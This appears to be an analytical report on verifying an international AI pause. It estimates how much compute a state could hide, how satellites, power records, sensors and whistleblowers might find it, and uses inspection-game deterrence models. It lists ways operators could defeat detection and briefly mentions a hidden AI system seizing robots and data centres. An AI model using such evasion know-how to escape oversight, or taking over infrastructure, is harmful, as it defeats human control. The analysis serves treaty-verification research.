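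Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how investigators would trace existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to conceal, and investigators would find the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The plan's supplement on hidden projects estimates how much compute China could hide from them if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. The team's discussion of *Plan A*, which lists further research topics, quotes a passage giving a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence.

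This estimate assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The second assumption is optimistic, because the American agency that enforces export controls had six officers for most of Asia. An earlier start would presumably give China more chips.

The range covers what China could acquire without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American analysts might still strongly suspect a project within it. This is the standard of proof for an accusation, which is higher than the standard for opening an inquiry. Under a treaty that allowed inspections on weaker evidence, a diversion of the same size might not stay hidden.

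The rest of the model estimates a date from the hidden project's compute and from assumptions about how much a compute shortage slows research, how many published methods the project can copy, and whether anyone finds it.

### From shares to chips

The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. The next table converts shares of that stock into numbers of chips, assuming 40% utilisation and the power consumption of current H100s, about 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips.

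| Case | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | Sites needed, at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 14 days | 200 MW | 20 |
| Project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 6 days | 500 MW | 50 |
| Median estimate before later detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 2 days | 1,500 MW | 150 |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1 day | 2,800 MW | 280 |

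Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project in 2029 would need less power and fewer buildings than this. But the deal takes full effect only in early 2030, when the world's stock of chips would be larger, so the same share of it would represent more chips.

The median of 1.5 million is three times the 500,000 in the scenario's story of Chinese cheating because the two figures measure different things. The median is an estimate of how much a competent diversion would collect, without accounting for the chance that the project is later found. The 500,000 is an assumption about one project that the story follows through the 2030s, not the model's estimate of what would remain after detection. The story may use a smaller project because it would have a better chance of surviving that long.

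Alexander writes that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The 1.5% left hidden is close to the high end of the supplement's range and twice the share that 1.5 million chips would represent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, and report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The other 1% includes small lawful sites, so it is not an estimate of what a state could hide.

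All these shares depend on knowing the total. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, and that many of the verification systems do not exist yet. The first objection is serious at this scale. If the two sides overlooked 1% of a stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 2 million, more than the median hidden project. American investigators could check TSMC's production records, but for chips made in Chinese factories they would depend partly on records that the suspect controls.

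### Detection after the deal begins

A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, so monitors would be very unlikely to catch it during any one run. The AI Futures Project expects that such a project would need years of research before it became dangerous, which would give monitors much more time. One reader calculated that the hidden project in the scenario would reach "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts, in about 2043, and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why this would take more than ten years when an unrestricted race would have taken one. The AI Futures Project replied that the hidden project would have far less compute.

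The team's other estimates roughly support this answer. The team estimates that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If every tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, a thirtyfold cut makes it about 14 times slower, so one year of work would take about 14 years. The team's confidence interval for the slowdown gives a range of 6 to 22 years. This calculation applies a figure for a tenfold cut to a larger cut than it was made for, but it shows where the estimate of a decade comes from.

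During that decade, the plan relies increasingly on detection methods that are not yet available. The supplement lists what the team calls AI "silver bullets", which are reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that could examine confidential material without exposing it. The team expects that governments with these tools would be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. It thinks someone would very likely detect a project the size of the one in the scenario even without them, but it is less sure of this. *Plan A* lists both technologies among those that researchers should try to speed up.

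The team's best guess is that a hidden project has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. It puts the chance of the deal itself collapsing or badly weakening by then at about 50%.

A hidden project can fail by being too slow as well as by being caught, so the 10% success rate doesn't determine the detection probability. If half of all hidden projects would be fast enough, a 10% success rate means that one in five of those escapes detection, which is a detection probability of 80%. If only one in five would be fast enough, half of those escape, and the detection probability is 50%. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to cheat.

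### What a search could notice at each size

The team's figures cover a state's whole stock of hidden chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten looked at individual buildings. They put the threshold below which sites become much harder to find at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody tries to hide them. If the operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

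The threshold depends mainly on cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller sites use equipment that attracts no attention. Standard 1-megawatt designs use air-cooled chillers, and buildings with central chillers make up 19% of American commercial floor space. At 0.1 megawatts, the equipment looks like the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of commercial buildings.

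The threshold describes how companies normally build and might not hold for a government trying to hide a site. A government could pay more to cool a 10-megawatt site with air-cooled chillers, though it would need so many that they might make the building look unusual. The evidence from real sites is also limited, since it comes only from Clymer's classifier.

The other methods have different weaknesses:

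| Method | What it can pick up | Access it needs | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and the shape of the building | None | Use small sites or ordinary-looking cooling |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in centimetre detail and from an angle | Permission to fly over the area | Close the airspace |
| Electricity records | A high load that hardly changes between day and night | Cooperation from the power company | Generate electricity on site |
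| Monitoring of internet traffic | Downloads of data and uploads of models | Access to communications | Disconnect the training network |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Sensors close to the building | Dampen the vibration |

The suspected government controls much of the access listed in this table. It can close its airspace, and it may own the power company. Without treaty rights to such access, foreign investigators would have to rely on satellites and espionage. Ground sensors are particularly useful for underground sites, where satellites can detect little, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

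Cryptocurrency mines can trigger false alarms in electricity records, and they could also provide a disguise for a hidden AI project. The largest American mines draw as much power as the entire hidden project in the scenario would need with current H100s. A government could disguise a large AI site as a mine without hiding its power consumption, and inspectors would have to go inside to identify the machines.

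A project with the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the team's estimates would be hard to keep below Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold, because it would need 150 sites of 10,000 each, or 1,500 sites of 1,000. If each of 150 sites had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, investigators would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. For the 50 sites of the smaller project, the chance would be 39%. These figures are probably too high, because sites that share a disguise would tend to be found or missed together. Finding one site would not reveal the others, but it would justify a much more intensive search.

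### A million unaccounted chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimated the largest possible hidden cluster from what is known about chip owners. Epoch AI counts 4.5 million chips without a named owner. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million untraced.

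Reducing the estimate from 4.5 million chips to one million is a judgement, and the paper describes the result as approximate. The million chips are unlikely to be in one place, so the largest hidden cluster could be far smaller.

The figure is an upper limit only for a project built from chips that nobody can trace to an owner. A state's project could be larger, because a government could order a well-known company to lend it chips, or a known importer could be unable to account for its chips, as happened with Megaspeed. The limit would also rise as factories made more chips, unless governments tracked the new ones.

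One million chips is about 5% of the 20.2 million in the tally, well above the 1.4% at the top of the team's range. The two estimates may be compatible, because Koopmanschap and Barten relied on public information, while the team assumes that two governments have opened the sales records and are looking for cheating.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. That is about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, again more than 1.4%, but only 0.33% of the scenario's 2029 stock of 200 million. Epoch AI's full range would be 0.15% to 0.8% of that stock. Smugglers may therefore already have moved enough hardware to supply a project within the team's range, if the Chinese government could collect the chips from their current users, though the chips would be several years old by 2029.

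### What whistleblowers and spies might add

Koopmanschap and Barten say that whistleblowers, informants and building permits might reveal sites that satellites miss, but they give no probability. They note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so these sources become less useful at the same sizes as satellite images do. They think it is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

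The only number in the debate over Plan A comes from a critic on LessWrong, who thought espionage had a more than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project. The critic was considering a world that had already dismantled its chip industry, where any such project would be conspicuous, and gave no calculation or time period. If the 70% applied to a decade, and the chance were the same every year, the chance of detection in the first year would be 11%. That rate would help against a slow research programme but would be of little use against a project that needed one more year.

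MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an operator who spreads training across many sites. It concludes that a combination of detection methods would make it "highly unlikely" that the operator could keep the project secret. More sites mean more buildings, deliveries and people to detect. But the conclusion rests on an argument about how the methods would work together, and the historical record is less encouraging, since the IAEA detected one of the four secret nuclear programmes that Roberts examined.

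Any estimate of the chance that a whistleblower would expose a hidden project is very uncertain, because it depends heavily on the number of staff and how likely each is to come forward. If a project employed 200 people, and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87%. It would be 18% with 20 people, or with 200 people who each had a 0.1% chance. Nobody has measured the individual chance for staff on a secret AI project, and it would depend on whether an informant could reach foreign inspectors safely. According to Rodriguez and Cox, whistleblower protections are among the policies Kokotajlo wants governments to adopt now.

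### How much of each estimate is calculation

| Estimate | What analysts calculated or counted | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute | The size of the diversion, given the model's inputs | How well each government performs and what evidence the United States would get |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing; it is an assumption in a story | The size of a plausible project |
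| About a million unaccounted chips | Chips without a named owner | How many of those chips investigators could trace |
| Sites of 10,000 mostly detectable | Heat, power and results from one classifier | How far the results apply to other sites |
| Hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 possible | Heat and power at each size | How much concealment helps |
| More than 70% from espionage | Nothing | The whole estimate |

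These estimates make a hidden project of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents plausible for a large state that prepares in advance. They give much weaker support for any particular detection probability. *Plan A* acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Even if the model is right, there is a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside an 80% interval.

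Both approaches could also be wrong at the same time, because both rely on the assumption that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Neither included a test of that assumption against a government that was trying to hide compute.

### Leaked algorithms

Critics of Plan A have focused on its rule that developers must publish their research, since a hidden project could read the results. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk and argues that legal developers should improve their models mainly by using more chips, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. It also wants regulators to favour methods that work only at large scale.

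This defence depends on how quickly published methods improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a hidden project that starts with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute and copies every published method could match the laboratory's pre-deal capabilities in about two years. One critic doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace of algorithmic progress. At half the pace, efficiency would grow about 2.4 times a year, and the project would need about four years. To hold it back for 13 years, regulators would have to limit the gain to about 1.3 times a year.

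Another participant in the discussion guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If only a tenth of the sixfold gain (measured in doublings) helped the hidden project, it would need 19 years to catch up. But a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform more computation in six days than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, so methods that work at the scale of those models would work for it too.

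Critics would instead restrict what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and developers' safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient method, each could still use it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from smaller groups, but not from the two most capable potential violators. According to podcast hosts who interviewed a member of the team, he conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, not the publishing rule.

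### Chip wear and small, efficient projects

The critic who trusted espionage also argued that most graphics processors break after about five years of use, so a hidden project would shrink if it couldn't replace them. If chips failed at a constant rate with an average life of five years, a stock of 500,000 in 2030 would fall to about 68,000 by 2040. A project that needed until 2043 might never finish. But the five-year figure is the critic's impression, and a careful operator could run some chips and store the rest as spares. Wear would also matter less if leaked algorithms let the project finish sooner.

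Another worry is that someone will discover a method that needs very little compute. One commenter assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If so, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brain-like systems at human speed, if anyone knew how to build them. The team replied that there have rarely been sudden new designs that need far less compute than the leading laboratories use, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success.

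That record is reasonable evidence against an early breakthrough, but Plan A would change the conditions that produced it. In the scenario, there are millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts by the mid-2030s. The plan would monitor them to prevent unauthorised AI research, so breakthroughs would stay rare only if that monitoring worked or if the much larger supply of research talent didn't make them more frequent.

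The danger from a small hidden project also depends on how much compute everyone else has. Some critics would rather dismantle the chip industry than let legal data centres grow. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips could then matter far more. They would be 0.05% of the total in the scenario's world of 200 million H100-equivalents, but about 5% if an agreement had reduced the legal stock to 2 million. With the smaller legal stock, the hidden project might become the most advanced in the world.

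The critic answered that such a project would struggle to turn its lead into power, because building robots, factories and more chips would be highly visible in a world without them. Under Plan A, a hidden AI system could try to take over robots and data centres that already existed. Kokotajlo did not think it was obvious which world would be safer.

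## Whether probable detection deters violations

None of the evidence so far shows that monitors would be certain to find a hidden project. But a state with a good chance of escaping detection might still decide not to start one. Its decision would depend on what it hoped to gain, what it would lose if caught, and how likely it thought detection was.

### When cheating stops paying

Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects and S the loss if monitors detect it, both compared with complying. If the detection probability is p, the violation brings (1 − p)G − pS on average. Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means:

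p > G / (G + S)

Cheating has a negative expected value when the probability of detection exceeds a threshold set by the gain from cheating undetected and the loss from being caught. The threshold is 50% when the gain equals the loss, 90% when the gain is nine times the loss, and 10% when the loss is nine times the gain. At the IAEA's target detection probability of 90 to 95%, cheating would have a positive expected value only if the gain were more than 9 to 19 times the loss.

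This formula applies only if detection deprives the violator of the gain. If detection comes too late, the violator keeps G even if caught, and the condition for deterrence becomes pS > G. No detection probability can then deter a state for which G exceeds S.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also penalise states that comply. If a is the false alarm rate and every false alarm leads to the full penalty, a compliant state loses aS on average. Cheating does not pay when:

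(p − a)S > (1 − p)G

The table shows the detection probability needed in each case.

| Loss if detected | No false alarms | 5% false alarm rate | 20% false alarm rate | No false alarms, but the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | 90.5% | 92% | No probability is enough |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 52.5% | 60% | No probability is enough |
| Twice the gain | 33% | 37% | 47% | 50% |
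| Nine times the gain | 10% | 14.5% | 28% | 11% |

False alarms matter most when the penalty is heavy. A heavier penalty lowers the detection probability needed to deter violations, but never below the false alarm rate. It also increases the average harm that false alarms do to compliant states, which gives them a reason to leave the agreement.

False alarms weaken deterrence only if they end in a penalty, so careful follow-up of flags helps to deter violations. In the earlier replay example, a single check flags honest operators about as often as cheating ones, so penalising every first flag would deter nobody. Penalising only records that fail three checks would solve this problem.

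### Why inspectors randomise

The formula treats p as fixed, but inspectors choose when and where to look, and a violator tries to anticipate them. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

One of the earliest models of inspection, by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, gives the inspector fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends it. In the smallest case there are two periods and one inspection, an inspection always reveals a violation in progress, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The state would cheat in whichever period it knew the inspector would skip, so the inspector has to randomise.

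In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, and the state cheats in that period with the same probability. If the state complies in the first period and the inspector uses the inspection then, the state cheats in the second period without being caught. Overall, the state complies throughout 44% of the time, cheats successfully 44% of the time and gets caught 11% of the time.

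Some cheating persists because perfect compliance would remove the inspector's reason to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs c and prevents a loss of L if the state is cheating. The inspector is indifferent about whether to inspect when the probability of cheating is c/L. If L is 100 times c, the state cheats 1% of the time. This probability does not depend on the penalty, so in this simple game a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections rather than less cheating.

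The game theorist Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that this changes if the inspector can commit to a plan and announce it. The inspector publishes the probability of an inspection but not its date, and a random device that both sides can check decides when it happens. In the two-period game, the state then cheats only if the inspector has used its only inspection in the first period, so the chance of a violation falls from 56% to 33%.

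Von Stengel's formulas imply that a heavier penalty reduces cheating. If an inspector has three inspections to use over twelve months and a state wants to cheat once, the chance of a violation under these formulas is 55% when the penalty equals the gain from cheating and 7% when it is nine times the gain. With the heavier penalty, a small chance of inspection each month is enough to deter the state, so the inspector can usually keep an inspection in reserve until the end of the year.

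All the remaining violations happen after the inspections run out, so a treaty should avoid a quota that a state can count down, such as the three or seven yearly visits discussed in the test-ban talks. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public random device.

Detection time can also enter the calculation directly. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) assumes that a violator gains an amount d in every period before detection and then incurs a penalty b. In one example, inspectors always come at the end of the fourth period and can make one extra visit after the first, second or third. Their best strategy is to choose the time of the extra visit at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. A violation then lasts at most 11/6 periods on average, whenever it starts.

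If the periods are quarters of a year, that is five and a half months. The state complies if b exceeds 11d/6. Without the extra visit, b would have to exceed 4d, so one randomly timed inspection cuts the necessary penalty by more than half. The reduction is smaller if inspectors sometimes overlook the violation. The same plan is best whatever the values of b and d, so inspectors can choose it without knowing how much a state wants to cheat. They would still need to know this to tell whether the plan deters the state.

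Avenhaus and Krieger add that when false alarms are unavoidable, announcing the inspection plan may induce compliance that an unannounced plan would not. But the announcement has to be credible. An inspectorate that is short of money or afraid of a diplomatic quarrel might skip visits, and a state that noticed would go back to cheating.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers use a similar idea when they design protocols for parties that distrust each other. They traditionally assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that an opponent will do anything to break them. Protocols that protect against the second kind of opponent are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell introduced an intermediate case in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, an opponent that is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They thought this described many businesses, political institutions and diplomats.

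Their protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy, so it has a 50% chance of catching tampering with one copy. If the first party prepares ten copies and the other opens nine, the chance is 90%. By the condition above, the basic version deters an opponent whose gain is less than its loss, and the ten-copy version deters one whose gain is less than nine times its loss.

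Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor is the guaranteed minimum probability of catching each attempt to cheat. It has to be defined per attempt because an opponent that cheats in only 1% of cases can't be caught in more than 1% of all cases, however good the protocol is. The detection probability in AI monitoring also applies to each attempt.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes that the operator of an AI data centre is a covert adversary and loses if it is caught even once. In computer security, it is usually the defender who loses after a single mistake.

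The assumption has limits for treaties. If a covert adversary cheats undetected, the protocol gives no protection against the consequences. Aumann and Lindell also require that honest parties never accuse a party that didn't cheat, which a power meter or satellite image cannot guarantee. Even when an honest party detects cheating, it may be unable to convince anyone else that it happened. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish as proof. States would need something similar if the penalty depended on other governments believing the accusation.

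### How people and states respond to the risk of detection

In the formula, doubling a small detection probability has about the same effect as doubling the penalty. But Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions day and night. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found about 75% fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks, but little or no effect a block or two away. Harsher punishment had a smaller effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) estimated that this reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20% among people who already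 had two such convictions.

Governments probably weigh risks more carefully than car thieves do, so a severe penalty might deter them more. But a leader may expect to leave office before sanctions take effect. The local effect in Buenos Aires also suggests that strict monitoring of declared data centres could push violations to hidden ones.

Tax authorities have run randomised experiments on whether a higher chance of detection deters evasion. In *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit*, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) report that Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes reported more tax than a control group, especially if they had more opportunity to evade, but those with high incomes reported less. One explanation is that wealthy taxpayers treated the audit as the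 start of a negotiation, as a powerful state might treat an inspection.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority audited a random half of them. The next year it sent some taxpayers letters that put their chance of an audit at 50% or 100%, and sent others no letter. Audits and letters both increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported, where there was almost no evasion.

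Independent reports from employers help explain why people pay taxes even though audits are rare. In the United States, the civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax. Under the formula, deterring fraud with that penalty requires a detection probability of 57%, but the government audits fewer than 1% of individual returns each year. For AI chips, the equivalent of an employer's report would be the sales records of a manufacturer that the monitored state does not control.

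States are harder to deter, because no court can force a powerful one to accept a penalty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union must have expected the United States to see a building of that size. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and construction went on for years. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

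Russia later tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014, Russia denied the accusation and then deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In both cases detection did not quickly deprive the violator of the gain, so the condition that applied was closer to pS > G, and S was small.

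Iraq's secret nuclear work shows that a state may also cheat because it expects inspectors to look elsewhere. But a list of violations can't show how often monitoring deters, because a government that decides against cheating leaves little public evidence. The treaty record is better evidence that detection fails to deter when no penalty follows than that probable detection fails to deter.

### Could a one-in-three chance be enough?

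In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a model of an AI pause to calculate the detection probability needed to deter a violation. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 32%.

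In this model, the only penalty for a detected violation is that the race resumes, without sanctions or attacks by either country. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter violations because both countries value the pause, which lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves the cost of racing. At this level of monitoring, detecting a violation would take 31 months on average, while the follower would need only 12 months to catch up with the leader.

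A heavier penalty would lower the threshold further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that such deterrence already exists without a treaty because no state can protect its large data centres. Sabotage can take away the gain as well as impose a loss, and it does not require a court or other countries' agreement to sanctions.

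Modest detection is therefore enough to deter violations if the penalty is credible and the gain is limited. But at the 32% threshold, a state that tries anyway has a 68% chance of success. Gan separately calculates the monitoring needed to keep that chance below a chosen level. Reducing it to 10% would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. In Gan's example, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start of the pause gives a detection probability of only 49%.

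Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that every finding is true, so 32% is not an estimate for real states. Deterrence also fails if a government misjudges the odds or believes it has found a gap that monitors have missed.

Sabotage has limits too, because a state can attack a hidden project only after finding it. If the probability of detection is 60% and an attack stops the project 70% of the time, the chance of preventing the violation is only 42%. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres may also not be credible, particularly over a small breach.

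### If success is decisive

The main objection to relying on a modest probability of detection is that the gain from some violations might far exceed any penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a state's ability to get its preferred outcome in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If advanced AI could provide this, the gain G might be 99 times the penalty S, and deterrence would require a 99% chance of detection. A successful violator could also prevent any later punishment, so detecting the violation afterwards would add nothing to S.

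The objection is stronger when we account for how long a violator needs to gain a decisive lead. Gan finds that if two countries are equally capable and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout, because the violator is ahead as soon as it starts. If a lead becomes decisive only after six months of full-speed progress, an agreement is still unworkable at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last for about a year.

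*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if monitors can detect a violation almost immediately, the violator has to complete the decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. This argument is strong for declared sites with working monitors and an agreed response, but it does not apply to a hidden project that monitors may take years to find.

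The value of a decisive advantage also has to be multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Suppose the advantage is worth 50 times the penalty, but only a tenth of undetected projects would achieve it. The average gain from an undetected project is then five times the penalty, and the detection probability needed for deterrence is 83% rather than 98%. In Gan's own model, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI second, because the leader develops faster after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters in that model only if the follower can use it immediately.

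The objection therefore holds for violations that are likely to be quick and decisive, but it does not show that most violations are like that. Deterrence depends on a government's own view of its chances, so an overconfident government is harder to deter.

### If every state fears AI

Some researchers think that a state which understood the danger would not want to cheat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. In their view, any AI powerful enough to defeat a rival's military would also be powerful enough to threaten the state that built it, and a race would carry risks of war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home.

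They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both comply and 1 if both race. If only one complies, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Cheating against a compliant partner therefore lowers a side's payoff from 10 to 2, so the gain from cheating, G, is negative and deterrence requires no monitoring.

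Monitoring would still be useful for reassurance, since each side wants to race if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a state does better by complying if it thinks the other side is more than 11% likely to comply. A moderately reliable monitoring system could easily provide that much confidence.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear of losing control does not stop a country from racing to build superintelligence. The United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it races. If monitoring and a timely response could stop more than half of such Chinese projects, the risk of holding back would fall below 10% and restraint would become the better choice.

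How much fear reduces G depends heavily on the perceived risk. In the example of the decisive prize, the average gain was five times the penalty. Suppose the project could also cause a catastrophe that would cost the state 100 times the penalty:

| Perceived chance of catastrophe if the project goes undetected | Average gain, as a multiple of the penalty | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
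| 0% | 5 | 83% |
| 2% | 3 | 75% |
| 4% | 1 | 50% |
| 5% or more | 0 or less | None |

Small differences in what governments believe could matter more than large improvements in monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. If so, fear might not remove the motive for violations, even when the danger is widely understood.

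A country may also be too afraid of the consequences to carry out the penalty. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a violation responds by restarting its own development. If a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the country would rather keep waiting than restart. Its rival knows this, so the threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible after about six months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. A penalty that does not involve racing, such as sanctions or sabotage, would avoid this problem.

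A state that fears superintelligence may not fear a slightly larger training run. States that consider AI very dangerous would presumably set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. A state could then gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the limit, at little extra risk to itself. The trust dilemma therefore describes a dash to superintelligence better than it describes small breaches.

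### Small breaches and a large dash

Once states allow some training again, monitors have to deter two kinds of violation. An operator might repeatedly let approved runs go slightly over their limits, or a government might use all its AI chips for one prohibited run. A single detection target would not suit either kind of violation.

Suppose a state commits a small breach every month, each with a 10% chance of detection, and stops if monitors catch it. Monitors have a 72% chance of catching it within a year. But if the penalty is only twice the gain from one breach, the state still gains on average from each breach, and over the year it expects to gain about five times what a single breach is worth.

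To deter violations, either the penalty or the chance of detecting each breach has to rise. A penalty of more than nine times the monthly gain would make even the first breach unprofitable. If the penalty can't exceed twice the gain, monitors would have to detect at least a third of individual breaches.

Penalties could also cover earlier breaches. If a state lost all its past gains when detected, plus twice that amount, the state in this example would do best to stop after three months. Monitors could identify earlier breaches by keeping sealed records for later replay, and a treaty could deduct the excess computation from the state's future allowance. With such penalties, slow detection is acceptable as long as the records survive and the breaches do not together produce a dangerous model.

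Small violations might add up if a state spreads them out. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could combine small violations against several parts of a monitoring system, and that this might make detection more or less likely than one large violation would. Monitors therefore have to total the excess across sites and over time. Von Stengel's version of the inspection game also allows for this, since each violation can bring a different reward, and the violation that completes a weapon may bring the largest.

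A dash calls for different goals, because a penalty after completion may be impossible:

| | Small repeated breaches | Large dash |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if undetected | Small each time | Possibly decisive |
| Detection goal | A third of individual breaches, if the penalty is twice the gain | 90% of attempts, if the gain is nine times the loss |
| Time allowed | Months, if records survive | Early enough to leave a response window |
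| Suitable response | A smaller allowance and closer inspection | An immediate halt, then sanctions or sabotage if it fails |
| Main danger from false alarms | Repeated penalties that drive compliant states out | Military action against a state that complied |

For a dash, p has to be the probability that other states stop the run, not just the probability that they eventually learn of it. At declared sites, a temporary shutdown while inspectors check the chips would also limit the harm from false alarms.

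The detection goal for a dash also becomes harder to meet as the stock of chips grows. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring must intensify to keep a 32% chance of detection within that time, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. A two-month delay in responding brings that point forward to 10.9 months, while halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to at least 31.8 months.
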